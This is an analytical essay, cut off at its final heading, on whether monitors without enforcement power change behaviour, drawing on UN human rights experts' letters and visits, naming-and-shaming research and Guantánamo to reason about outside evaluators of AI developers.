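# Can monitors without enforcement power change the behaviour of AI developers?

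## What a monitor without enforcement power is and how it could have influence

A monitor is a person or body that examines someone else's conduct and reports on it. Examples include prison inspectors, parliamentary committees, air accident investigators and the outside researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some monitors also have enforcement power, meaning the legal authority to fine, ban, license or give orders, but many do not. Those without it can ask questions, make visits, publish their findings and recommend changes, but the government or company they examined decides what to do next.

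AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, receive much of their outside scrutiny from monitors without enforcement power, so it matters whether these monitors can change developers' behaviour. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing before a model's release depends on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators.

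A monitor can have a legal right to information without having enforcement power. The power to compel access lets it make a body hand over documents, open its doors or send a witness, while the power to compel change lets it make that body act differently. Monitors often have one power without the other. According to PARI's *Oversight in Parliament* (2025), a policy brief from a South African research institute, that country's parliamentary committees can summon anyone to give evidence but can only make recommendations, so a minister does not have to act on what a witness said. A right to receive a reply similarly obliges the body to answer but lets it decide what to say.

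### The UN's independent experts

The standard example of a monitor that cannot compel access or change is the UN's special procedures, a system of independent experts who report on human rights. The UN Human Rights Council, which consists of member states, creates each mandate by resolution. At the end of 2024 there were 60 mandates, 46 on a theme such as torture or education and 14 on a single country. Governments, non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions nominate candidates, a consultative group recommends one, and the Council's president makes the appointment with the member states' approval (Northeastern University, *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session*, 2026). Mandate holders are unpaid, usually have another job, and rely on one or two UN staff each. *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (Nolan, Leibl and colleagues, 2025),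 a handbook for activists who want to use the system, states that "Special Procedures do not have enforcement power."

The experts can send letters, make visits and write reports. The UN calls the letters communications. The experts send urgent appeals to try to stop violations that are under way or about to happen, allegation letters about violations that have already happened, and other letters to comment on laws and policies, including drafts. The recipient typically has 60 days to answer, or as little as 48 hours when the letter concerns draft legislation. The UN then publishes the letter, with any reply, in an online database. A government that doesn't reply faces no penalty, but the public can see that it didn't reply. Companies get these letters too. In 2024 the experts sent 665 communications to 124 states and 145 non-state actors, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities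 of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025).

A mandate holder can make an official visit only if the government invites them. By the end of 2024, 19 states had never been visited by a mandate holder, and 16 of those had received requests but accepted none. UN cost-cutting also halved the number of country visits in 2026, according to a joint statement published by ISHR (2026), a Geneva human rights organisation. At the end of a visit, the mandate holder announces preliminary findings, and later presents the Council with a full report and recommendations. Every mandate holder also submits an annual report to the Council, often on a theme that cuts across countries.

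### Who monitors AI developers

The monitors of AI developers are a mixture of state bodies and private groups. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments; OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with them as voluntary agreements. Among the private groups are METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and reviews developers' safety claims, and Apollo Research. OpenAI lists three things it asks of outsiders: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. In 2026 some evaluators also began to work inside developers with part of the access an employee has, an arrangement for which the 

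The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research groups, has proposed terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. One of the terms is that no developer should own or govern the evaluators it admits.

For now, developers have most of the power over how they are monitored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." This could change, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

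Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the field's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to people who move between the evaluation groups, the developers and charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. METR told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that it takes no funding from the leading developers. That answers the concern about money but not the one about social ties. AI companies and safety officials attribute those ties to the small size of the research community.

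### Four routes to influence

A monitor that cannot give orders has an effect only if someone else decides to act. It can prompt them to act in four fairly distinct ways.

The simplest way for a monitor to have influence is to tell the monitored body something it did not know. British and American government researchers found what CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes as previously undiscovered vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic then made concrete security improvements, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Such influence can happen in private, and it depends more on the monitor's skill than on its independence from the company. This approach does not work if the body already knows about the problem and has chosen to accept it.

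A monitor can also strengthen insiders who already want change. A post on an LSE blog explains that Britain's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, is a valued ally of the Treasury because both want departments to spend well. Something similar could plausibly happen inside an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a product ships on time. A team under that pressure would have a stronger case if it could cite an outside monitor's finding.

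A monitor can damage a body's reputation only if it publishes its findings and reaches an audience whose opinion the body cares about. A 2018 audit called Gender Shades showed that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii erred far more often on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies released new versions within seven months and narrowed the gap. But a monitor that creates bad publicity may not be invited back. For a similar reason, the UN's working group on enforced disappearances keeps the details of its humanitarian cases confidential, in the hope that states will cooperate more.

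Finally, a monitor can supply facts to someone who does have power, such as a court, regulator, legislature, investor or customer. According to Nolan and colleagues, Ecuador's Constitutional Court cited a UN letter about forced labour on Furukawa's plantations when it held the company responsible in 2024 and ordered more than $41 million in compensation. For AI developers, an insurer might have this kind of power. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could give them the data they need to offer cover. If an insurer made its terms depend on an audit, the auditor's findings would have financial consequences for the developer without any new law. The monitor's independence matters a great deal here, because a judge or an underwriter has to trust findings that they cannot check themselves.

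### Five levels of response

"The company responded" can mean almost anything, so it helps to have a scale. Suppose a monitor reports that a developer's safeguard against questions about biological weapons fails in less common languages. The developer's response could reach any of five levels:

1. A reply. The developer acknowledges the finding, or disputes it.
2. A promise or disclosure. It undertakes to fix the safeguard, or publishes failure rates that it had kept to itself.
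3. A changed document. It rewrites its safety policy to require tests in those languages.
4. A changed practice. Its staff run the tests before the next release and hold the release back if the safeguard fails.
5. A change that lasts. Staff still run the tests several models later, when public attention has moved on.

Bodies do not always move through these levels in order. A government can free a prisoner while ignoring the letter that asked it to. But responses at the lower levels take little effort and are easy to count, which makes them tempting measures of success. British departments formally accept nearly 90% of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, compared with 40% for other departmental committees, but an acceptance is a promise, which is level two on the scale. The same LSE post quotes the researchers Benton and Russell warning that nobody can be confident of success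 without information on what departments then did.

Lasting change is particularly hard to confirm with AI because developers keep altering their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so a monitor would have to repeat its checks.

### Why influence is hard to prove

A monitor's influence is the difference between what the monitored body did and what it would have done without the monitor. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so even a lasting change that follows the monitor's work doesn't prove that the monitor caused it.

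The developer may have been about to change anyway. Developers often revise their safety policies, and a monitor may well recommend a change that is already in a draft. The developer has good reason to welcome such a recommendation, since it requires no extra work.

Another possibility is that the scandal that led to the monitor's creation also caused the change. Brundage and colleagues note that oversight of cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters, and a disaster frightens managers, customers and legislators whether or not an inspector is appointed afterwards. Other events can also affect the outcome. UN experts spent 2023 and 2024 pressing Bangladesh to drop its case against Rozina Islam, a journalist who had reported on the government's handling of the pandemic, and a court acquitted her in August 2024. Nolan and colleagues credit both domestic advocacy and UN pressure.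 But mass protests also drove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, from office that month, so it is hard to say how much the UN experts' letters contributed to the acquittal.

Brookings' *Catalysts for Rights*, a study of the UN experts, found that democracies responded positively to the experts' letters significantly more often than other states did. The letters may work better on democracies, or democracies may have been readier to act in the first place. Similarly, developers that admit evaluators may already have taken safety more seriously. If so, anyone comparing them with developers that keep evaluators out would credit the evaluators with a difference that existed before they arrived.

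The share of a monitor's recommendations that a developer accepts can greatly overstate the monitor's influence. In an invented example, a monitor makes 20 recommendations and the developer accepts 12. Both have reason to publicise this 60% acceptance rate. However, internal plans from before the monitor arrived show that the developer already intended to do 5 of the 12. A year later, the developer has carried out 4 of the other 7, but a large customer had independently required one of those 4. The monitor can therefore reasonably claim 3 changes, or 15% of its recommendations.

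Subtracting every change that was already planned can underestimate the monitor's influence, because developers don't always carry out their plans. If 2 of the 5 planned changes had stalled for lack of a budget, and the monitor's report got them funded and finished, the count should go back up to 5, or 25%. Acceptance rates also miss problems that a developer fixes before the monitor arrives, and Brundage and colleagues think the prospect of outside review may prompt such fixes. The rates also count every recommendation equally, so a monitor can get a high rate by asking for less.

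Better evidence comes from comparing organisations that a monitor examined with similar ones that it did not. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to Gender Shades comes close to this. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies the original audit had named. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group when the follow-up tested them. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, those two should have had error rates closer to the others'. The comparison is rough because it covers only five companies, the named companies were not chosen at random, and there is no earlier measurement for Amazon or Kairos to show how fast they had been improving.

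## Letters and public reports from UN human rights experts

The UN's experts publish their letters to governments along with any replies, so the correspondence is a good source for studying how governments respond to a monitor that cannot give orders. There are thousands of letters, many of them about a named person who was in prison or under threat. Researchers have sorted the replies by whether the government did anything about the problem, and found that it did in a small share of them.

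### From complaint to publication

According to Brookings, the Human Rights Council's code of conduct allows the experts to act on information from a victim, or from any person or group that acts in good faith and claims direct or reliable knowledge of a violation. The information must be clear, and it can't come only from the mass media. Suppose police arrest a trade unionist and her family hears that officers are beating her. Her sister, her union or a local human rights group could write to the special rapporteur on torture, the special rapporteur on freedom of association, or both.

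The experts don't have to act on the submissions they receive from victims, and Limon and Piccone (2014), in *Human Rights Special Procedures*, found that the experts take up only a small proportion of them. When Brookings studied the system in 2010, the UN had no consistent way of cataloguing incoming complaints, so nobody could calculate what share led to a letter. Campaigners said the UN did not even confirm receiving their messages. The statistics on how governments respond therefore cover only cases that an expert chose, perhaps because the evidence was strong or because a letter seemed likely to help.

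The experts would send an urgent appeal if the trade unionist was still in custody when they took up her case, and an allegation letter if she had already come home with broken ribs. UN staff deliver both through the country's diplomatic mission in Geneva.

The letters follow a standard pattern. They set out the facts as others have reported them to the experts, explain the relevant human rights standards, describe the experts' concerns, and end with questions and requests for action. On 7 October 2026, for example, experts from five mandates wrote to the European Commission, Parliament and Council about a package of proposed changes to EU food safety law, including its rules on pesticides and biocides (UN Special Procedures, 2026). They worried that the changes would harm farmers, rural workers and their families. They said they were writing "to seek clarification" and did not present their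 information as proven.

The UN keeps most letters confidential until the 60-day reply period ends. This gives a government time to correct a mistake or quietly release someone before anyone can accuse it of giving in to pressure.

In the letters that Brookings examined, governments took an average of 124 days to reply, and only about 38% of replies came within two months. If governments are no faster now, most replies arrive after the letter is made public at sixty days, so anyone who checks the record on the day of publication can't tell whether a government will reply late or not at all.

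The online database goes back to 2011, and anyone can search it by expert, country, region or date. The UN also lists the letters in three reports a year to the Human Rights Council. For example, the UN Human Rights Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025) covers letters from December 2024 to February 2025 and replies from February to April 2025.

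### How often governments act

In 2010, a Brookings team led by Ted Piccone set out to produce a comprehensive public study of what the experts achieved, because none existed. The researchers sorted government responses to 8,713 letters into five categories. The letters were sent under 17 mandates between 2004 and 2008, to 174 states and ten non-state bodies. The researchers also interviewed more than 230 people and groups, including nearly 30 current and former experts, and Piccone visited Spain, Morocco, the United Kingdom, Indonesia and Colombia.

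Out of every 100 letters, about 51 received no reply at all. Another 8 received a reply that did not address the allegation, and in 21 cases the government denied the allegation without showing that it had looked into it. About 15 received an answer that engaged with the allegation but was incomplete. Only 3 or 4 received a reply showing that the government had taken steps to address it. (The remaining 2 were awaiting translation.)

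Brookings' summary is more encouraging, reporting that governments took steps to address the allegation in some way in 18% of cases. That figure combines the 3.5% in the top category with the incomplete answers, which include cases where governments had only begun to check whether a claim was true. An inquiry is worth something to a prisoner's family, but it can go on for years without reaching a conclusion.

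Limon and Piccone's later analysis supports the lower figure. They found that governments answered about half of the letters and that 8% of the answers, or about 4% of all letters, reflected or resulted in substantive steps. In the earlier data, the equivalent share of answers was about 7%.

Piccone's team concluded that the letters have limited influence but "in general are ineffective". It still called the experts as a whole one of the most effective tools of the international human rights system, largely because of their country visits.

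These percentages could be too high or too low. The researchers relied on what governments wrote about themselves, and a government can claim to have opened an inquiry when it hasn't. But officials, campaigners and the experts themselves told the researchers that some letters had prompted action even though the government never replied in writing. The researchers counted a joint letter once for every mandate that recorded it, so a case with four signatories could appear four times. They did not try to prove that the letters caused the steps that followed, which they thought virtually impossible.

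The subject of the letter seems to make a big difference. Governments reported taking steps in response to 1.4% of letters about freedom of expression and 2.0% of letters about human rights defenders, meaning activists, lawyers and others who work for people's rights. The figure was 12.1% for letters about the sale of children and 11.4% for letters about education, though some of these groups are tiny, with only 35 letters about education. A plausible explanation is that governments usually jail journalists on purpose, but few want children to be trafficked, so a letter may tell them about a failure they would like to fix. Nearly two thirds of all the letters concerned free expression, human rights defenders or torture, so the low overall success rate partly reflects the experts' decision to write about the hardest subjects.

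Democracies did better than other states, mainly in the content of their replies. They reported steps in about 6% of cases, against about 2% for other states, or 28% against 11% if incomplete answers are included. Reply rates were similar, with democracies leaving 47% of letters unanswered and other states 53%.

Letters signed by more experts are also not clearly more persuasive. Governments ignored or gave an irrelevant answer to 58% of joint letters, compared with 63% of letters from a single expert. But they flatly rejected 23% of joint letters and only 15% of single-expert letters, and joint letters received a slightly smaller share of positive responses. One possible explanation is that experts write jointly about the most contentious cases, in which governments would have denied everything anyway.

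### What the UN's reply rate measures

The UN publishes the share of letters that receive a reply, but no regular count of how many led to action. The 2012 figures come from the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the twentieth annual meeting of special rapporteurs/representatives* (2013), and the 2019 figures from its *Twenty-sixth annual meeting of special rapporteurs* (2020).

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2024 |
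|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 603 | 669 | 665 |
| States that received letters | 127 | 151 | 124 |
| Non-state recipients | not given | 54 | 145 |
| Letters with several signatories | 75% | 79% | 90% |
| Published reply rate | about 40% | 45.14% | 46.62% |

The reply rate appears to have risen slightly, but the UN changed how it counts replies over that period. In 2012 it seems to have counted any reply. Since 2018 or 2019 (UN documents give both dates), it has counted only substantive replies and not, for example, notes that merely acknowledge the letter.

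The UN Human Rights Council reported 349 replies to the letters sent in 2024, of which 308 were substantive. Dividing 308 by 665 letters gives 46.3%, slightly less than the published 46.62%. Counting all 349 replies gives a rate of 52%, compared with 50% for 2019. So on something like the old definition, the rate rose from about 40% in 2012 to a little over 50% in 2024. However, the 2012 figure was for states, and by 2024 a large share of the recipients were companies and other non-state bodies. It is therefore hard to tell whether governments have become more responsive or whether the experts are writing to recipients who are more likely to reply.

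Some letters received more than one reply, so the share of letters with at least one substantive answer is probably a bit lower than the published rate. But the published rate also leaves out late replies, which lowers it. Of the 463 replies the experts received in 2024, more than 100 appear to have been answers to letters from earlier years. They don't count towards the 2024 rate, and they came too late for the rates the UN had already published.

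A more serious problem is that a reply can count as substantive without reporting any improvement. A three-page defence of a journalist's imprisonment counts as much as an announcement of her release. In the Brookings sample, governments answered about 49% of letters and reported taking steps in response to 3.5%, or roughly one reported step for every 14 replies. If Limon and Piccone's 8% still held in 2024, fewer than 30 of the 349 replies to that year's letters would show any substantive action. An AI developer could similarly achieve a perfect reply rate by answering every finding from a monitor with a well-argued refusal.

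Reply rates help identify states that refuse to engage at all. In *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, ISHR looked at states that received ten or more letters in 2025. The United States and Israel received the most letters and gave no substantive replies. Pakistan, Thailand and India gave few or none, although all three sat on the Human Rights Council, whose members are supposed to set an example. Most people would call several of these countries democracies, so we can't assume that the advantage Brookings found for democracies in 2004–2008 applies to a given country.

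### Three individual cases

Brookings describes several cases in which a government reported taking steps, and they are not equally convincing as evidence of the experts' influence.

The best example is from India. In May 2007, the UN's special representative on human rights defenders wrote to the government about an LGBT activist whom police had held by force in a police station and assaulted verbally and sexually. The government replied in November that the victim had made no complaint, but that the local police superintendent's office had investigated anyway and found misconduct by two officers, who were facing disciplinary action. Since nobody had filed a complaint, the letter probably prompted the investigation, though activists may have raised the matter with the police informally. The government did not say in its reply whether the officers were punished.

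In Bahrain the result was better for the victims, but the experts' role is less clear. In October 2004, the authorities detained two human rights defenders and about a dozen other people at a peaceful protest. The special representative sent an urgent appeal about the two defenders in November. Three weeks after it arrived, the king ordered the release of everyone detained over the protest. The timing suggests the appeal may have helped. But the order also covered people the appeal was not about, so the king may have been making a broader political decision to ease tensions.

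Bangladesh is an example of a government that did not engage. It took six years to answer two letters that the special rapporteur on the sale of children sent in 2004. It may have done something useful in the meantime, but if so it did not tell the experts, and they had no means of making it answer sooner.

Cases like the Indian one suggest that letters work best when they alert someone senior who did not know about the problem and has no stake in hiding it. A letter could do little if the person reading it had ordered the arrest.

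### Letters to companies

At first, the experts rarely wrote to companies or international organisations. Brookings counted 28 letters sent between 2004 and 2008 to ten non-state bodies, including Coca-Cola, the pesticide maker Syngenta, a gold-mining company in Ghana, the World Bank and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. The experts now write to far more of these bodies, and often send similar letters to everyone involved in a problem. In 2024, for example, they did this over arms transfers and development projects that damage the environment and local communities.

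The early recipients were more forthcoming than governments. They did not reply to 9 of the 28 letters, or about a third, compared with half for states. They at least partly addressed the allegation in 16 cases, and none rejected an allegation outright without evidence. But they reported taking steps in only 2 cases. With so few letters, one or two different answers would change the percentages a lot. Also, six of the ten recipients were bodies such as development banks and charities rather than companies, and these may have had special reasons to cooperate with the UN.

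A company has reasons to reply that a government may lack. Its customers and investors might read the letter, and it employs staff to deal with criticism. Those staff can also make a reply sound more cooperative than it is. A company that promises to review its suppliers has reached only the second of the five levels of response, and the experts have few resources to check what it does next.

Companies are also subject to the law, so a letter can matter even if the company ignores it. The letter about Furukawa's plantations, for instance, had its most visible effect through Ecuador's Constitutional Court. The experts sometimes approach courts directly. In 2024 they submitted legal opinions to the supreme courts of India and the United States and to the International Criminal Court, among others.

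An AI developer could receive one of these letters. In 2024 the experts on privacy, education, racism and the sexual exploitation of children all wrote reports that dealt with AI or other new technologies. The experts may also write about abuses that have not happened yet if the risk is high. But they would have to present the matter as a human rights issue, which would be easy for an app that produces sexual images of children and harder for a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. An expert with one or two staff would also struggle to judge the technical part of a developer's answer.

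### Working groups that decide individual cases

Two of the UN's working groups handle complaints differently from the individual experts, and their contrasting records help show what the letters lack.

The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention decides whether a particular person's imprisonment is arbitrary. It sends the complaint to the government, which has 90 days to comment, and passes any answer on to the person who complained. Its five members then publish an opinion. The procedure is slow, and when Brookings examined it the group issued fewer than 50 opinions a year. But governments responded in 80% of the 189 cases from 2004 to 2008, while they answered fewer than half of the individual experts' letters. In 27% of cases, the government said that the prisoner had been freed.

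Several factors may explain this difference. The group asks for one specific thing, which the government can do quickly. Its procedure resembles a court's, and it can decide a case without the government's answer, so a government that stays silent risks losing by default. Its members come from each of the UN's five regional groups. Several people told Brookings that this makes it harder for a hostile government to dismiss the group as a tool of its rivals.

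The 27% is not the group's success rate, because many detentions end by themselves, when a sentence runs out or a prosecutor loses interest, and nobody compared these prisoners with similar ones whose cases the group did not take. In 2024 the group issued 71 opinions and learned that at least 50 people covered by its opinions had been released. Those opinions may date from any year, so dividing 50 by 71 would not give a release rate.

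The Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances has a much harder task. It asks governments what happened to people who vanished, often after soldiers or police took them away. By the time of the Brookings study, it had received more than 50,000 cases, and governments had clarified about 20% of them. Governments reported taking action in response to 4% of its letters between 2004 and 2008. In 2024 it sent governments 1,198 new cases and clarified 212.

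Freeing a prisoner can make a government look merciful, but explaining a disappearance may mean admitting to a murder and naming the officials responsible, which gives the government a strong reason to keep quiet. Similarly, monitors of AI developers will probably find it easier to persuade a company to fix a faulty safeguard than to persuade it to disclose an old incident that could lead to a lawsuit.

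When a case is resolved, the disappearances group records whether the government or the original source supplied the information. This stops both the government and the group from taking credit for something the victim's relatives found out. Other monitors could usefully copy this practice.

### Does public criticism change what governments do?

Letters are a fairly quiet form of pressure, but the experts also criticise governments openly. In 2024 they issued 389 press releases and submitted 181 reports. Other governments, campaign groups and newspapers also criticise governments in public. Political scientists call this "naming and shaming", and since the 2000s they have used data on many countries to test whether it works. The best-known studies cover UN resolutions and criticism by campaign groups or other states, so they are only indirect evidence about the experts' letters.

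In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton measured how much criticism 145 countries received from the UN, Amnesty International and the Western news media between 1975 and 2000, and what their governments did afterwards. Governments under criticism often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they seldom reduced killings and torture, and some became more violent. She offered two explanations. A government may be able to change its election law but unable to control its police. Or it may allow an election to please its critics and then use violence to make sure it wins.

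Amanda Murdie and David Davis (2012) were more optimistic in *Shaming and Blaming*. They used news reports to track criticism of governments by more than 400 international human rights organisations between 1992 and 2004. The governments these organisations targeted tended to treat people better afterwards. But criticism from abroad was associated with improvement only when human rights groups were also active inside the country, or when other governments and international bodies added their own pressure. Interviewees similarly told Brookings that the UN experts' recommendations often made progress because a local group spent years campaigning for them.

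In *The Cost of Shame*, James Lebovic and Erik Voeten (2009) examined what happened to foreign aid after the UN Commission on Human Rights, the Human Rights Council's predecessor, passed a resolution condemning a country. The World Bank and other multilateral lenders committed substantially less money to condemned countries, but direct aid from individual governments did not fall overall. Lebovic and Voeten think the resolutions supplied information about abuses and gave lenders political cover for a decision they might otherwise have found awkward to defend. The Commission had no power over the World Bank's budget, so this is a clear example of a critic having an effect through someone else who did have power. The study doesn't show whether losing the loans led governments to behave any better.

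Who makes the criticism also matters, according to Rochelle Terman's work. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shaming*, studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records and make recommendations. States were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but they were also more likely to accept a partner's recommendation than a similar one from a state with weaker ties to them. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that criticism from a rival can backfire, because leaders can present it as an attack on the nation and win support at home by defying it.

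It is unclear how this applies to the UN's experts. They serve in a personal capacity, so a government can't easily dismiss them as agents of an enemy, but it also has no alliance with them to protect. Some governments still respond with hostility. According to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's human rights chief told the experts in 2013 that she was aware of personal remarks and verbal attacks against them, and she also drew attention to reprisals against people who had cooperated with the UN. Such reprisals fall on the complainants, who have much less protection than the experts.

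These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A government can accept a recommendation, lose a loan, hold an election and go on torturing prisoners in the same year. A researcher could conclude that the criticism worked or failed, depending on which of these they count. The studies also look at different critics, and a resolution that dozens of states have voted for is a bigger event than a press release from one organisation.

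Selection bias is a harder problem, because critics pay most attention to countries where abuses are bad or getting worse. A simple comparison will therefore make criticism look useless or even harmful. Criticism can also look more effective than it is if critics speak up at the height of a crackdown, since things may improve afterwards simply because crackdowns do not last forever. Researchers adjust for a country's past record, wealth and wars, but they cannot adjust for a government's private plans.

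The data on abuses are also flawed. Many studies use scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that both organisations have become stricter and better informed over the decades, so the same behaviour now gets a worse score. After correcting for this, Fariss found improvement where the raw scores had shown little or none. A monitor of AI models could have the same problem, since finding more dangerous behaviours might only mean that its tests have improved.

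More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that pressure does harm. In *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2021) re-examined statistical evidence that governments respond to pressure over one right by violating another. They found little support for this claim after correcting problems in how earlier models handled cause and effect.

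## Visits to countries and places of detention

On a visit, a UN expert can look into the cells, read the custody register and ask prisoners what happens at night, whereas an expert who writes a letter has to rely on what the complainant and the government choose to tell them. The people Brookings interviewed considered visits the experts' most effective tool. But the experts can only go where a government lets them, and they have sometimes decided that a restricted visit would be worse than none.

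### From request to report

Most visits start with a request from the expert. According to Human Rights in China, a campaign group, an expert may choose a country because its human rights situation has recently changed, because it is linked to a report the expert is writing, or because a visit is likely to have an effect. If the government agrees, it issues an invitation and the two sides settle the dates.

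Many governments have issued a standing invitation, which the UN Human Rights Council defines as an open invitation to all the thematic experts, announcing that the state will always accept their requests to visit. In practice, as ISHR's *Obtaining a country visit* explains, the expert still needs a separate invitation for each trip, although a standing invitation puts the government under more pressure to give one. In one United Nations count, a special rapporteur had asked 57 governments for a visit, and ten of them responded but never made a firm invitation, because of scheduling problems or because they disagreed with the terms. Five of those ten (Guatemala, Iran, Lebanon, Malaysia and Thailand) had standing invitations.

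The terms in question are a standard set of guarantees that the experts ask every government to give before they travel. The experts agreed a first version in the late 1990s, and the UN Human Rights Council published a revised one in 2017. The government promises that the expert can:

- travel anywhere in the country, including restricted areas
- enter any prison, detention centre or place of interrogation
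- speak to anyone, including prisoners, in confidence and without supervision
- see any document that is relevant to the mandate.

The government also promises that nobody will be threatened, punished or prosecuted for talking to the expert. This promise and the promise of private conversations depend on each other. A prisoner is unlikely to describe a beating while a guard is listening, and even a private conversation is dangerous if the guards can punish him for it afterwards. An employee who talked to an outside evaluator in front of a manager would face a milder form of the same problem.

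The promise about reprisals is the hardest to enforce, because prisoners are still in custody when the expert goes home after a week or two. The UN Secretary-General's yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN brings victims' cases to other governments but does not protect anyone directly. Personal attacks on the experts have also continued, and in 2024 some involved the experts' families, according to the UN Human Rights Council. CIVICUS's *Independent Special Procedures under attack amid reprisals, sanctions, and de-funding* warns that such attacks also weaken the local groups that supply the experts with information.

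After an official visit, the government sees a draft of the expert's full report to point out factual errors before the report goes to the Council. An expert who is in a country for a conference can also meet people informally, but ISHR notes that such trips don't lead to a report or recommendations.

Follow-up is weaker. The experts sent 292 messages in 2024 following up on cases they had already raised, but Brookings found no systematic process for checking what became of their recommendations. A return visit would be the best check, but UN budget cuts have left each expert with one official visit a year, so returning to one country means giving up a first visit to another.

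### Which governments let the experts in

The experts made 57 visits to 44 states in 2024, down from 80 visits to 60 states and territories in 2014, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Over the same decade, the number of standing invitations rose from 110 to 129. Counting invitations would therefore suggest that governments had become more open, even though visits fell by more than a quarter. The UN attributes the recent drop in visits to its own lack of money, so governments aren't responsible for the whole fall.

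Refusals are still common. In the five years to the end of 2024, 91 countries received no visit, and 80 of them had been sent at least one request. Twenty-four accepted no visit despite having five or more requests pending.

By March 2026, China had 21 unanswered visit requests from the previous five years, Indonesia had 18, and India and South Africa had 17 each, according to ISHR. These totals are an imperfect measure of a country's cooperation, because experts send more requests to countries where they expect to find problems or hope to be welcome. Colombia also has many pending requests, but it hosted nine visits in the same five years. Pakistan had 12 pending requests and has not hosted a visit since 2012.

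Governments are also selective about which experts they admit. The special rapporteur on torture had 40 visit requests pending and the working group on disappearances had 38, the two highest totals of any mandate. Some states answer letters but refuse visits, and others boycott particular experts or restrict them to certain regions. Eight states, including Iran, Israel, Myanmar and North Korea, refused access to the expert whose mandate covers their country. A government can therefore build a respectable record of cooperation by inviting experts on subjects that don't embarrass it.

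Sometimes a government agrees to a visit but not to the standard terms. According to the UN Human Rights Council (2022), this prevented Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, from making a planned visit to Singapore. The best-known such dispute involved the United States.

### Guantánamo from the outside

The United States opened its prison at the Guantánamo Bay naval base in Cuba in January 2002, to hold men it suspected of links to terrorism. In June 2004, five UN experts asked to visit it together. Their mandates covered torture, arbitrary detention, health, religious freedom and the independence of judges. In October 2005, the US government offered three of them a one-day tour, without private interviews with detainees. The experts said they would come if they could hold the interviews. The government did not agree, and in November the experts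 cancelled the visit.

They published a report anyway, in February 2006. They used the government's answers to a questionnaire, declassified US documents, reports by the press and campaign groups, information from detainees' lawyers, and interviews with former detainees in Britain, France and Spain. They concluded that the United States was detaining the men arbitrarily, that some of the interrogation methods it had authorised were degrading, and that the violence of some force-feeding amounted to torture. They called on the government to close the prison.

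The experts could establish some of this from a distance. They could compare the government's stated legal reasons for holding people without trial with international law, and official memos showed which interrogation methods the government had approved. It was harder to establish what was happening inside the prison at the time, because the former detainees had already left and the experts could not examine hunger strikers or ask guards for their account.

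According to Human Rights Watch (2006), the US government tried to undermine the report by emphasising that the experts had turned down an invitation, instead of responding to their findings. Human Rights Watch thought the experts were right to avoid "the charade of a show tour."

Arguably, the experts should have taken the tour. They could have described exactly what officials had stopped them from doing and published the same report with some first-hand observations. They would have lost little and removed the government's main objection. The government also argued that the International Committee of the Red Cross could already speak to the detainees. But the Red Cross normally gives its findings only to the authorities, in exchange for regular access, so the public could not learn from its visits whether the allegations were true.

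Martin Scheinin, an earlier holder of Ní Aoláin's mandate, gave the best argument for refusing after he visited the United States in May 2007 and failed to get private interviews at Guantánamo. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Findings on visit to United States by Special Rapporteur* (2007), he wrote that the experts ask every country for unmonitored interviews, which in many places are essential for protecting detainees, and that an exception for the United States would "give a wrong message to the world." In October 2006, the torture rapporteur, Manfred Nowak, had postponed a visit to Russia because officials there said that private interviews and unannounced inspections would break Russian law. He would have found it much harder to insist on them if he had already agreed to visit Guantánamo without private interviews.

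The refusal protected the standard, but no UN expert inspected the prison for another 16 years. When an AI developer offers an evaluator restricted access to its systems, the evaluator also has to decide whether to accept or refuse, and might have to consider how that decision would affect what other developers offer later.

The 2006 report added the experts' authority to an already large campaign, but it probably caused little of what followed. The prison held almost 500 men when the report came out and about 240 when President Obama ordered its closure in January 2009, an order that Congress then obstructed. Between those dates, the US Supreme Court ruled against the government in two major cases, allied governments pressed for their citizens' return, and President Bush said that he wanted to close the prison.

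### Guantánamo from the inside

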